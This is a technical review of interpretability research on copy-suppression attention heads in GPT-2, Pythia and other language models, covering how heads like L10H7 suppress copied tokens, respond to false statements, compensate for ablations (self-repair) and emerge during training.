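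The effect of sentence form supports an explanation based on copying. The unmodified model gives the true answer less often when the second sentence repeats the form of the first than when the forms differ. A factor of 10 works better than 5 when the form is repeated, and 5 works better otherwise. Campregher and colleagues found this pattern in all nine combinations of three forms that they tried. An exact repetition gives induction heads more to match, so they should promote the false word more strongly, and L10H7 and L11H10 would have to suppress it more to compensate.

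The researchers also replaced "Redefine" with other openings, including "Repeat", "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". Each main head in GPT-2 small favored the same answer as before, although its strength varied somewhat. So the two negative heads do not depend on the statement being marked as a redefinition.

### Recalling facts or suppressing copies

Ortu and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 favour the true answer by lowering the probability of the false one, not by retrieving "Apple" from what the model learned in training. They still describe the edit as strengthening the model's factual recall, and later papers call the two heads "factual recall heads", although that name suggests retrieval. Researchers who replicated the work dispute whether the heads lower a word's probability because the word is false or because the model is about to copy it.

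When the prompt contains a false statement, the copied word is always the false word, so we can't tell whether the heads suppress copies or only falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues therefore put the true word in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Multiplying the heads' attention to "Apple" should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress copies, but should make little difference if they suppress only falsehoods.

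The share of true answers fell steadily as the factor rose. GPT-2 small gave the true word in fewer than 90 per cent of cases at a factor of 5 and fewer than 70 per cent at a factor of 10. Whether the statement is true or false, the edit makes the word that the heads attend to less likely, so it improves the task score when the statement is false and harms it when the statement is true.

The fall is smaller than the rise of about 46 points on false statements, but this difference could arise without any sensitivity to truth. When the prompt says "Apple", copying and memory both promote that word, so it should have a larger lead over its rivals than a false word would. The same reduction in its logit would then change the answer less often.

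A weaker version of the selective account may also hold, in which the heads lower the probability of any word they attend to but attend less to true ones. Multiplying an attention weight by 5 would preserve this difference without revealing it. Comparing the unedited attention weights on true and false statements would test this. McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression implies the opposite, because L10H7 should attend at least as strongly to a word that both copying and memory promote as to one that only copying promotes.

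Wiegman and colleagues instead conclude that the heads are "copy regulators", which make copying a false word less likely and copying a true one more likely. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in true answers, or with L10H7's weights, which lower the probability of most words it attends to, regardless of what the sentence claims.

A difference in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Wiegman and colleagues also tracked the two words' probabilities after applying a softmax to the logits. If a prompt contains both answers and a head lowers the false one's logit, the true one becomes more probable, just as "war" did when L10H7 lowered "love". That increase could look like the effect of a head copying the true word. Showing that a head does copy it would require evidence that the head attends to the true word and directly raises its logit.

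On present evidence, general copy suppression is the better description of L10H7 and L11H10. It fits the results for both true and false statements, and it is the same behaviour McDougall and colleagues found in ordinary text.

### Prompts that already contain the answer

Many of the true answers in this experiment don't require recall, because the prompt already contains them. Campregher and colleagues found that the true word was part of the subject in 62.3 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Microsoft Office 2007", where the product's name begins with the name of its maker. A model that cannot copy the false company from the first sentence can still copy the true one from the product's name.

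At a factor of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71 per cent of the prompts whose subject contained it and on 23 per cent of the rest. About 4,400 of the roughly 5,300 true answers therefore came from prompts that already included the answer. Once the two heads have lowered the false word's probability, the model often has no strong alternative. When the subject didn't contain the true answer, the model gave neither the true nor the false word 45 per cent of the time.

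This is consistent with copy suppression, although "Nintendo" would also be a copied word because it appears in the subject. The edit multiplies only the heads' attention to the false answer. Any suppression of "Nintendo" stays at about its normal strength, so the false word is suppressed much more.

Dotsinski and colleagues found a related problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only statements that the model completes correctly when no false sentence comes first. But even without that sentence, the true word was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. For the larger model, Pythia-6.9B, it was the top prediction for 9,137.

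The main result survives a stricter selection. Dotsinski and colleagues assembled 6,098 prompts on which GPT-2 small did know the answer, in the sense that it completed the plain statement correctly. Multiplying the two weights by 5 raised the true answers from 304 to 2,722. Among the cases where the model gave one of the two words, that is a rise from 5 to 46 per cent. (Their paper calls the edit an "ablation", although it strengthens the heads.)

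The average combines very different results across topics. A classifier sorted the original prompts into 26 categories, and more than half fell into two of them, cars and computers. Nearly all the prompts in these two are about which company makes a product. After the edit, the model gave the true word more often than the false one in those two categories and in internet and telecoms. In every other category, it still mostly gave the false word.

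Dotsinski and colleagues take this as a sign that different topics rely on different heads. They may be right, but the difference in how often the subject contains the answer could produce much of the same pattern even if the heads were the same. They also found that the edit had less effect on a second dataset, MQuAKE. Only 228 of its prompts passed their selection, which is too few to say much about particular topics.

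### Changing the wording instead of the heads

Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The prompt still contains the false statement, but the model no longer has to finish a sentence it has just seen. With no change to any head, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 2,158 of 4,329 prompts and the false one on the other 2,171. The new wording had about the same effect as multiplying the attention weights.

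With the edit added to the question format, the model gave 2,751 true answers and only 175 false ones. The paper reports this as 94 per cent factual, but that figure leaves out about 1,400 prompts on which the model gave some other word. As a share of all prompts, true answers rose from 50 to 64 per cent. The edit almost eliminated copying of the false word, but much of the probability that word lost went to other wrong words.

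The opening word made a smaller difference. The rate of true answers from the unmodified GPT-2 small ranged from 1.9 per cent with "Review" to 6.4 per cent with "Assess". With the edit, it ranged from 31 per cent with "Review" to 50 per cent with "Validate". Even "Fact Check" led to fewer true answers than "Redefine", both before and after the edit.

### Larger models and heads that change sides

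The experiment also works in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Ortu and colleagues took three heads, L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, and multiplied their attention to the false word by 5. The share of true answers rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The attention maps are just as misleading as in GPT-2 small, since the main heads that favour the true answer and those that favour the false one all attend to the false word.

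Campregher and colleagues repeated the test with true statements on this model. At a factor of 10, the model gave the true word less than 70 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly produced "the" or "also". So these three heads, too, lower a word's probability whether or not the word is true. The larger model relied less on finding the answer in the subject. The subject contained the answer in only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts, and on the rest the edit still raised true answers from about 30 to about 40 per cent.

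Campregher and colleagues then compared heads across subjects. In GPT-2 small, the most influential heads varied in strength, but the direction of their effect did not change. The kind of answer mattered much more than the kind of subject. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads were influential for one kind of answer and nearly inactive for another. L20H18, for example, mattered for locations and languages but not for organisations.

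Two heads favour the false word on some prompts and the true word on others. L24H5 favours the false word when the answer is a location and the true word when it is a language, and has little effect when it is an organisation. Its average contribution over the whole dataset is 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A search based on averages would miss this head, although it has a considerable effect on individual prompts. The other head, L18H10, has an average contribution of 0.00.

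A head can change the difference between the two logits by acting on either word, so this result does not show that L24H5 copies locations and suppresses languages. Campregher and colleagues decomposed the head's OV circuit and found mostly geographical words, nearly all related to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. If L24H5 promotes a fixed group of such words, it could favour the false answer in one category and the true answer in another, depending on which answers belong to that group. Finding out whether it ever suppresses the word it attends to would require measuring its effect on that word separately.

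The same ambiguity affects earlier work on heads that favour memorised facts. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts in which a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" precedes a question about Poland's capital. In Pythia-1.4B, a "memory head", L15H7, favours "Warsaw" over "London". This paper too measured only the difference between the two words, so the head could have been promoting one or suppressing the other. Its weights contain many geographical terms, which suggests that, unlike L10H7, it promotes the true capital.

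Yu and colleagues scaled the head's value vectors at every position instead of a single attention weight. With a factor of −0.7, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 86 per cent and the share of true answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent. The negative factor reverses what the head writes, so a head that promoted "Warsaw" would now suppress it. Amplifying the head was much less effective, raising true answers only to about 50 per cent. The same settings also failed on CounterFact, where both true and false answers became less common.

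Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads can switch between favouring the false answer and the true one when the prompt changes, even if the topic stays the same. They tested Google's Gemma-2b on world capitals, giving it either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. Of the four heads that most favoured the false answer with the single sentence, two favoured the true answer with the paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that the roles described by Yu and colleagues generalise.

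The Gemma result comes from knocking out whole heads and measuring the final probabilities, so it includes the reactions of later layers, and the two heads' own writes may not have changed sign. Li and colleagues saw signs of such reactions when they combined knockouts that had each helped on their own. Against the coherent paragraphs, the probability of the true answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three, but fell to 0.14 with ten. Wiegman and colleagues, by contrast, found in GPT-2 that boosting several heads together could have a larger effect than the separate boosts would suggest. Whether the effects of edits add up seems to depend on the model and on which heads are combined.

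In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta, Dotsinski and colleagues found no pair of heads as dominant as L10H7 and L11H10. One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the false word, while many heads each slightly favoured the true word. Switching off L27H20 or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true word raised the share of true answers from 15 per cent to at most 22 per cent.

Suppression may be less concentrated in this model. But about half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer, and Dotsinski and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens can be unreliable in larger models, so they may have missed heads that suppress copies less directly.

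## Removing the copying heads: how the negative heads respond

L10H7's attention depends on what earlier heads have written, so removing the heads that copy a word also changes how strongly L10H7 suppresses it. Wang and colleagues came across this in the indirect object task when they mean-ablated all three known name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though these three heads are the main source of the model's preference for "Mary".

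The researchers then repeated path patching on the ablated model. Several heads that had only slightly favoured "Mary" were now the main contributors to the right answer. The negative heads opposed it less than before, and L10H7's contribution had turned positive.

This is an example of self-repair, in which later components change their output in a way that offsets the removal of an earlier one. The negative heads need no dedicated backup mechanism for this, because they suppress a prediction less when it is weaker.

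### The heads that take over the copying

Wang and colleagues called eight heads "backup name movers" that had a direct effect of more than 2 per cent after the knockout and did not belong to another group. They found that, in the intact model, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 resemble name movers in where they attend and what they write. L10H2 and L11H9 attend about equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and raise both. L11H2 favours the first "John".

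The paper describes the eighth head, L9H7, inconsistently. The head attends to the second "John", and it copies that name according to the main text but writes negatively according to the appendix. The appendix is probably right. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so removing other heads in layers 9 and 10 cannot change L9H7's output. If L9H7 favours "Mary" after the knockout, it must have done so before, most likely by making "John" less likely.

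By the same reasoning, L9H0 can't have changed its behaviour either, so "backup" is a misleading name for these two heads. They were already helping, and they stand out after the knockout because the larger contributors are gone.

### Why the negative heads suppress less

L10H7's attention to "Mary" depends on what the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 write when they promote that name. When these heads are removed, L10H7's query matches "Mary" less well, so L10H7 attends less to the name and subtracts less from the name's logit.

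McDougall and colleagues changed only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, replacing it with the name movers' output on sentences with three unrelated names. They then compared the attention on "Mary" with the attention on the first "John". The average difference was only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, so neither head attends much more to "Mary" without the name movers' original signal. A head that could identify "Mary" without that signal would still have attended more to "Mary".

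The weights show the same dependence. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, the researchers computed

M = MLP0(W_E)ᵀ × W_OVᵀ × W_QK × MLP0(W_E)

where W_OV belongs to the name mover and W_QK to the later head. An entry of M measures how strongly the later head attends to one name when the name mover has copied another, and on the diagonal the two names are the same. The researchers used the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. For each name in the text, they ranked all the names that the name mover might have copied by the attention they would draw to it. A median rank of 1 means that copying "Mary" typically draws the later head to "Mary" more than copying any other name would. For a head that ignored the name movers, the median should be about 71.

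Both negative heads had a median rank of 1 with every name mover in an earlier layer. The backup heads L10H2, L10H6, L10H10 and L11H2 had medians between 114 and 141, so a name mover that copies "Mary" makes them attend less to "Mary". L11H9, another backup head, fits this pattern less well, with medians from 39 to 116. L10H0, which Wang and colleagues classed as a name mover, had medians of 112 and 140 with the two name movers in layer 9, so it responds to them much as a backup head does.

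| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Response when name movers promote "Mary" | More attention to "Mary" | Less attention to "Mary" |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Response when the name movers are gone | Less attention, so less suppression | More attention, so more copying |
| Resulting change in the logit difference | Rises | Rises |

After the name movers are knocked out, the negative heads and the backup name movers both compensate by making "Mary" more likely. L10H7, a negative head, attends less to "Mary" and so suppresses the name less. L10H10, a backup name mover, attends more to "Mary" and so boosts it more.

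### The 39 per cent share

To find how much each later component contributes to self-repair, McDougall and colleagues measured its direct contribution to the logit difference in the intact model (x) and again after ablating the name movers (y). The share of component c is

share = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), with the sum running over all the components after the name movers

L10H7 and L11H10 together had a share of 39 per cent. The table illustrates the calculation with invented numbers chosen to give about the same result.

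| Component | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| L11H10 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Backup head A | 0.2 | 1.7 | +1.5 |
| Backup head B | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.9 |
| Another head | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | −1.9 | 1.7 | +3.6 |

The two negative heads account for 1.4 of the total change of 3.6, or 39 per cent. In this example they still work against "Mary" after the ablation, but less than before, and the formula counts that change as repair. A head can therefore have a large share of self-repair without supporting the right answer. The 39 per cent is a share of what the later components restore together, not of what the name movers had supplied.

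The paper isn't entirely clear about which heads were removed. Its text refers to all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the plot shows L10H0 among the later heads that respond. So the 39 per cent figure is probably for removing only L9H6 and L9H9.

The researchers attribute nearly all of this share to copy suppression, because the negative heads no longer attend preferentially to "Mary" without the name movers' signal. That seems right for this task, but the result covers only one kind of sentence in one model. Other components account for most of the self-repair, including the backup heads, which work by a different mechanism.

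### What the later heads read from the name movers

In the simplest version of copy suppression, L10H7 detects a predicted word by the word's unembedding direction. McDougall and colleagues tested this by adding scaled copies of L9H9's output to the residual stream that a later head uses for its query, leaving the head's other inputs unchanged. The more they added, the more the negative heads attended to "Mary". The same happened when they added only the part of the output along the unembedding vector of "Mary", although that direction accounts for only part of L10H7's attention.

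Adding L9H9's output should reduce the backup heads' attention to "Mary". The part of that output along the unembedding vector did not consistently do so. In another experiment, the researchers removed the unembedding direction from what the name movers and L10H7 pass into later queries. The contributions of most backup heads hardly changed, so these heads must be responding mainly to something else that the name movers write.

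Nobody has identified that other signal. It may indicate that a name has already been copied, without identifying which one. The backup heads could not rely on the unembedding direction alone, and the negative heads rely on that direction only partly. The evidence that name movers control the negative heads is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how they do it.

### When the missing head is itself a negative head

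Later components can also offset the removal of a suppressing head by making the word less likely themselves. In ordinary text, for example, L11H10 suppresses a repeated word more when L10H7 has not already done so. McDougall and colleagues were surprised that this interaction made little difference to the KL divergence, so the only evidence for it in web text comes from the loss.

The circuit for the indirect object task shows a larger interaction. Wang and colleagues' results for removing the two heads from the isolated circuit look like this when set against the complete circuit:

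| Negative heads removed | Logit difference | Change from complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | |
| L11H10 | 3.13 | +0.03 |
| L10H7 | 3.27 | +0.17 |
| Both | 4.07 | +0.97 |

Removing L10H7 adds 0.94 if L11H10 is already removed but only 0.17 if L11H10 is present, as one would expect if L11H10 takes over most of the suppression.

L10H7 directly lowered the logit difference by about 1.9 on the TransformerLens notebook's eight prompts, yet ablating only this head barely changes the model's preference for "Mary". The ablation result alone could therefore make the head seem to do little. The prompts and set-ups differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

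The figure of 0.03 for L11H10 is harder to explain. Only an MLP follows this head, so no later attention head can replace it, and path patching in the whole model showed that it had a large effect. L11H10 may do less in the isolated circuit than in the full model.

### How L10H7's contribution can turn positive

Weaker suppression explains why L10H7's contribution moves towards zero after the knockout, but not why it becomes positive. A head that always lowers the name it attends to can still favour "Mary", because the logit difference rises whenever L10H7 attends to "John" and lowers that name instead.

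This example assumes L10H7 lowers any name by 3.0 per unit of attention. The attention weights below are invented, but the last row uses the measured difference of 0.08 between "Mary" and the first "John".

| | Attention to "Mary" | First "John" | Second "John" | Change in "Mary" logit | Change in "John" logit | Contribution to logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers present | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.80 | −0.30 | −1.50 |
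| Name movers removed | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.60 | −0.81 | +0.21 |

L10H7 lowers both names in both rows, and its OV weights stay the same. Its contribution becomes positive because it now lowers "John" more than "Mary". Calling L10H7 a copying head because of the positive number would misdescribe its effect on the attended token.

This explanation is an inference. McDougall and colleagues compared "Mary" only with the first "John", and L10H7 still attended slightly more to "Mary". Attention could therefore change the sign only if the second "John" also matters. There is a hint of this in another version of GPT-2 small, trained at Stanford. The researchers found a head in that model that also opposed the correct name less after they removed the name movers. Even before the removal, the head attended equally to the correct name and the second mention of the other name.

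Another possibility is that L10H7 lowers "John" more per unit of attention than it lowers "Mary", since the residual stream at each position also holds information from the rest of the sentence. The two experiments also differ, because Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, while McDougall and colleagues changed only what the negative heads received from them. Measuring L10H7's attention to all three names after a full knockout, along with its direct effect on each name's logit, would settle the question.

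The order of the layers may explain why L10H7 changed sign and L11H10 apparently did not. The backup heads in layer 10 run in parallel with L10H7, so L10H7 cannot respond to their output. By layer 11, these backup heads have promoted "Mary", so L11H10 again has a prediction to suppress.

### Self-repair beyond GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested this guess in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

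The model still compensated for ablations. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's top answer, and late MLP layers, which had been lowering that answer's logit, lowered it less. These are the same two responses as in GPT-2 small, but in whole layers instead of single heads. For ablations further into the network, more of the compensation came from the MLPs, and at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLPs lowering the logit less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

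McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have made self-repair stronger in GPT-2. The hypothesis was never really needed to explain the negative heads' self-repair, because any component that responds to a prediction by opposing it will oppose it less when the prediction weakens.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this kind of response "anti-erasure". In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They found this in individual MLP neurons as well as attention heads. In the small model Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most for a removed head had usually been lowering the correct token's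 logit before the removal. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

Their main experiments removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text, and measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. For a head that lowers the correct token's logit, such as L10H7 in the indirect object task, self-repair should be negative.

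Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A single ablation can therefore get both the size and the sign of a head's direct effect wrong.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from another head or neuron. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. In an invented example where the correct token has a logit of 15 and the removed head had added 0.5, shrinking the divisor by 2 per cent raises the logit by about 0.3, which makes up for more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 per cent of a head's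 direct contribution on average, but advise treating the figure as a rough guide. Normalisation cannot explain why L10H7's contribution changed sign, because dividing by a different positive number only rescales it.

Rushing and Nanda also found that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. When the researchers fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to copy names. This suggests that the backup heads are ordinary copying heads, and that another head has usually copied the name already. If so, they act as backups because of the order of the layers, which requires no special training to handle damage.

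Opposition also appears between whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed that output from the next layer's input, the opposition weakened, and in some layers, mostly early ones, it turned into support.

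The change of sign resembles L10H7's, but Patrawala and colleagues measured the angle between two layers' whole outputs, not the effect on a particular word. They also found that MLPs account for most of the reversal, and that GPT-2 was one of two families in which neighbouring layers did not consistently oppose each other. A general tendency for layers to correct their neighbours' outputs is therefore unlikely to explain the negative heads in GPT-2 small.

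## Other models, and when suppression appears in training

Most of the evidence so far comes from one trained copy of GPT-2 small, but researchers have found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models. L10H7 is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and suppression also matters when reading attention diagrams from other models. Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when a suppressing head appears.

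### GPT-2 medium and Pythia

McDougall and colleagues repeated their test of the QK weights on every head in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The test measures how well a prediction of a token matches an earlier occurrence of that token. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that contributed most strongly against the right answer on the indirect object task. The chance that two heads picked at random would both be among those three is about 1 in 25,000.

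This agreement is informative because the two measurements have little in common. The QK test uses no sentences and ignores what a head writes, while the direct contributions depend on what it writes in particular sentences. Still, McDougall and colleagues don't report a figure for GPT-2 medium comparable to the 76.9 per cent, so it is unclear how much of these heads' behaviour copy suppression explains.

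Unlike GPT-2, the Pythia models were trained without dropout and use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in them too, but it was weaker. This evidence comes from comparing anti-induction scores with suppression of indirect objects, rather than from analyzing weights. Suppression can therefore form without dropout or a shared embedding matrix, though either might make it stronger. The three heads that lower the probability of false statements in Pythia-6.9B are further examples.

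Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the circuits they found for the indirect object task, earlier layers already predict both names strongly, and the copy-suppression heads help the model by lowering the probability of the repeated one. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, earlier layers mainly predict "Mary", so L10H7 suppresses that name.

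When Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit through training in Pythia, they kept only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference. That rule excludes any head that behaves like L10H7, whose ablation raises it, so their results can't show that suppressing heads always help in Pythia. McDougall and colleagues instead scored heads by how strongly they suppress the correct name, and found heads in Pythia that suppress it.

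### Recent open-weight models

No published study seems to have tested copy suppression in a current open-weight model. The study of false statements in Llama 3.1 8B looked for heads that favour the true answer, but did not test whether those heads respond when the model predicts a token copied from earlier in the text.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which compares prompts with and without a negation in Google's Gemma 3 12B. For 1,540 pairs, the researchers ran the negated prompt but replaced the part of head L31H13's output that comes from the answer tokens with its value from the prompt without the negation. This raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129, making it about 14 per cent more probable, and made the alternative about 3 per cent less probable.

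So the negation changes L31H13's output in a way that disfavors the original answer, but this does not establish that the head suppresses that answer. The head could be copying the answer in both cases, but more weakly with the negation. If it added 0.30 to the answer's score without the negation and 0.17 with it, restoring the old value would produce much the same rise. Showing suppression would require checking that the head's contribution is negative in the negated run. Showing copy suppression would also require evidence that the head attends to the answer because earlier layers predict it.

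### Suppression in one-layer models

In very small models, researchers can inspect every head. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models without MLPs or normalisation on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence contains two names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, after which the model should produce the other name. With six names there are only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that a model is large enough for the task, but doesn't show whether it can handle new names.

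A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads, accuracy was perfect. One head attends to the two names at the start and raises both. The other attends to the repeated name's second mention and to the name that occurs once, and its output is closest to the direction "correct name minus incorrect name". When the model adds the two outputs, their contributions to the incorrect name largely cancel.

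The first head's OV eigenvalues are those of a copying head. In the second head, half are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. A complex eigenvalue *a* + *bi* comes with a partner *a* − *bi*, and the pair describes how the head acts on a two-dimensional family of logit patterns. In suitable coordinates, the head turns a pattern into *a* times that pattern plus *b* times a different one. If *a* is negative, attending to a pattern subtracts from it and also changes the logits of other tokens. Adhikari interprets this as the head subtracting from the other name.

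Eigenvalues describe combinations of tokens, however, and they can mislead about any single token. Consider an invented head with only two names to deal with:

| Token the head attends to | Change in "Mary" logit | Change in "John" logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | +1 | −2 |
| "John" | +3 | −3 |

The eigenvalues of this table are −1 ± 1.41i. Both have negative real parts, yet the head raises the logit of "Mary" when it attends to "Mary". The eigenvalues sum to −2, which must equal the sum of the diagonal entries, +1 and −3. So when negative real parts outweigh positive ones, attending to a token lowers its own logit on average, but the eigenvalues don't identify which tokens this happens to.

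The second head in Adhikari's model has both positive and negative eigenvalues, so even the average diagonal entry could have either sign. With six names, the individual diagonal entries would be a more direct guide. Adhikari also notes that the two heads' roles are not cleanly separated, since part of the second head's output points towards the correct name and towards the sum of the two names. Copy suppression requires a head to respond to an earlier prediction, but the second head cannot respond to the first head's output because both are in the same layer.

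Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer, two-head model to sort lists of ten numbers and examined the diagonal of each head's OV circuit. Early in training, both heads copied numbers they attended to. On lists whose neighbouring numbers were close together, the range of numbers that one head copied gradually shrank, and then its OV diagonal turned negative across the whole vocabulary. The other head copied every number. The two heads had similar QK circuits, so they attended to much the same tokens but had opposite effects.

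Whether a suppressing head formed depended on the data. For lists with similar average gaps, very uniform gaps left the second head almost switched off. More varied gaps produced a suppressing head, and still more varied ones made the two heads copy different ranges of numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that on simple lists, a small correction to the first head's output justifies the weights it needs, but a second copying head does not.

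### Pythia models first prefer the repeated name

Checkpoints saved during training can show whether a model develops suppression before or after the copying it opposes. Dahiya and Blondin tested three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on the indirect object task throughout training. They measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which the correct name had the higher logit, so guessing would score 0.5.

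All three models started with accuracy near 0.5 and became worse than guessing before they improved. The 160M model's accuracy fell to 0.317 at step 2,000, when its average logit difference was −0.753. The lowest accuracies for the 410M and 1B models were 0.293 and 0.363. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, the 160M model had trained on roughly 4 billion of its 300 billion training tokens by step 2,000. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000, so the drop in accuracy was not visible in the loss curve.

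The model favoured the repeated name only relative to the correct one. At the low point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent, and on nearly 99 per cent of prompts its top prediction was neither. The dip also appeared in all nine additional 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked, and it was deeper on 34 sentences they wrote by hand, where accuracy was 0.029.

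To find the cause, they used one set of prompts to select heads that seemed to harm the answer, and different prompts to test them. In the 160M model, this selected 21 of the 144 heads. They then replaced each selected head's output at the final word with its average over prompts in which no name is repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B. In a further test on the 160M model, none of 200 control sets, matched for where the heads attended and how strongly they wrote, came close to the selected set.

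To test whether these heads copied the repeated name or favoured it in some other way, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the name's first mention with those for another name. In the 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, which showed that the heads were copying whichever name they read.

The timing agrees with the other Pythia study. At the low point, L4H6 was one of the five heads in the 160M model that most favoured the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues found that it began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over the role. A label such as L4H6 therefore identifies a head's position in the model, and the head's function can change within one training run.

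### The suppressing head develops later

To find the head that helped most at the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin then replaced one head at a time with its average output. The logit difference fell most when they replaced L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model. They traced each head back through the checkpoints, measuring its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and its direct output along that name's unembedding vector.

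| Model and head | Training step | Attention to the repeated name | Direct output towards that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, L8H9 | 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.02 |
| | 2,000 (low point) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| | 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| | 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| | 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M, L12H12 | 2,000 (low point) | 0.062 | −0.01 |
| | 3,000 | 0.722 | −0.25 |
| | 143,000 (end) | 0.336 | −2.11 |
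| 1B, L11H0 | 1,000 (low point) | 0.014 | −0.03 |
| | 143,000 (end) | 0.527 | −7.27 |

When accuracy was lowest, L8H9 gave the repeated name less than 1 per cent of its attention and hardly affected the name's logit. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, the head gave the name most of its attention and had begun to suppress it.

Between step 3,000 and the end of training, L12H12's attention to the repeated name fell by half, while its output against the name grew more than eightfold. Someone comparing only the attention maps from these two checkpoints would conclude that the head had come to matter less for that name. Part of the growth in output might reflect a change in the overall scale of the residual stream, which the raw projections do not correct for, but a rescaling would not affect their sign.

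Like L10H7, these heads lower the probability of the name they attend to, but here that name is the wrong one, so they help the model choose the right one. Replacing L8H9 at the end of training cut the 160M model's logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, although the model still preferred the right name on 78 per cent of prompts.

### Moving the finished head into the early model

The table shows that suppression and accuracy rose at about the same time, but something else could have caused the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the model at its low point, left everything else unchanged, and ran the model normally.

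| Model | Logit difference at low point | With the finished head | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% |

The last column compares each gain with the total improvement between the low point and the end of training. Copying eight randomly chosen heads into the early model instead closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. Even multiplying the output of the immature L8H9 by 16 hardly helped, leaving accuracy at 0.363, so the head still had to learn where to attend and what to write.

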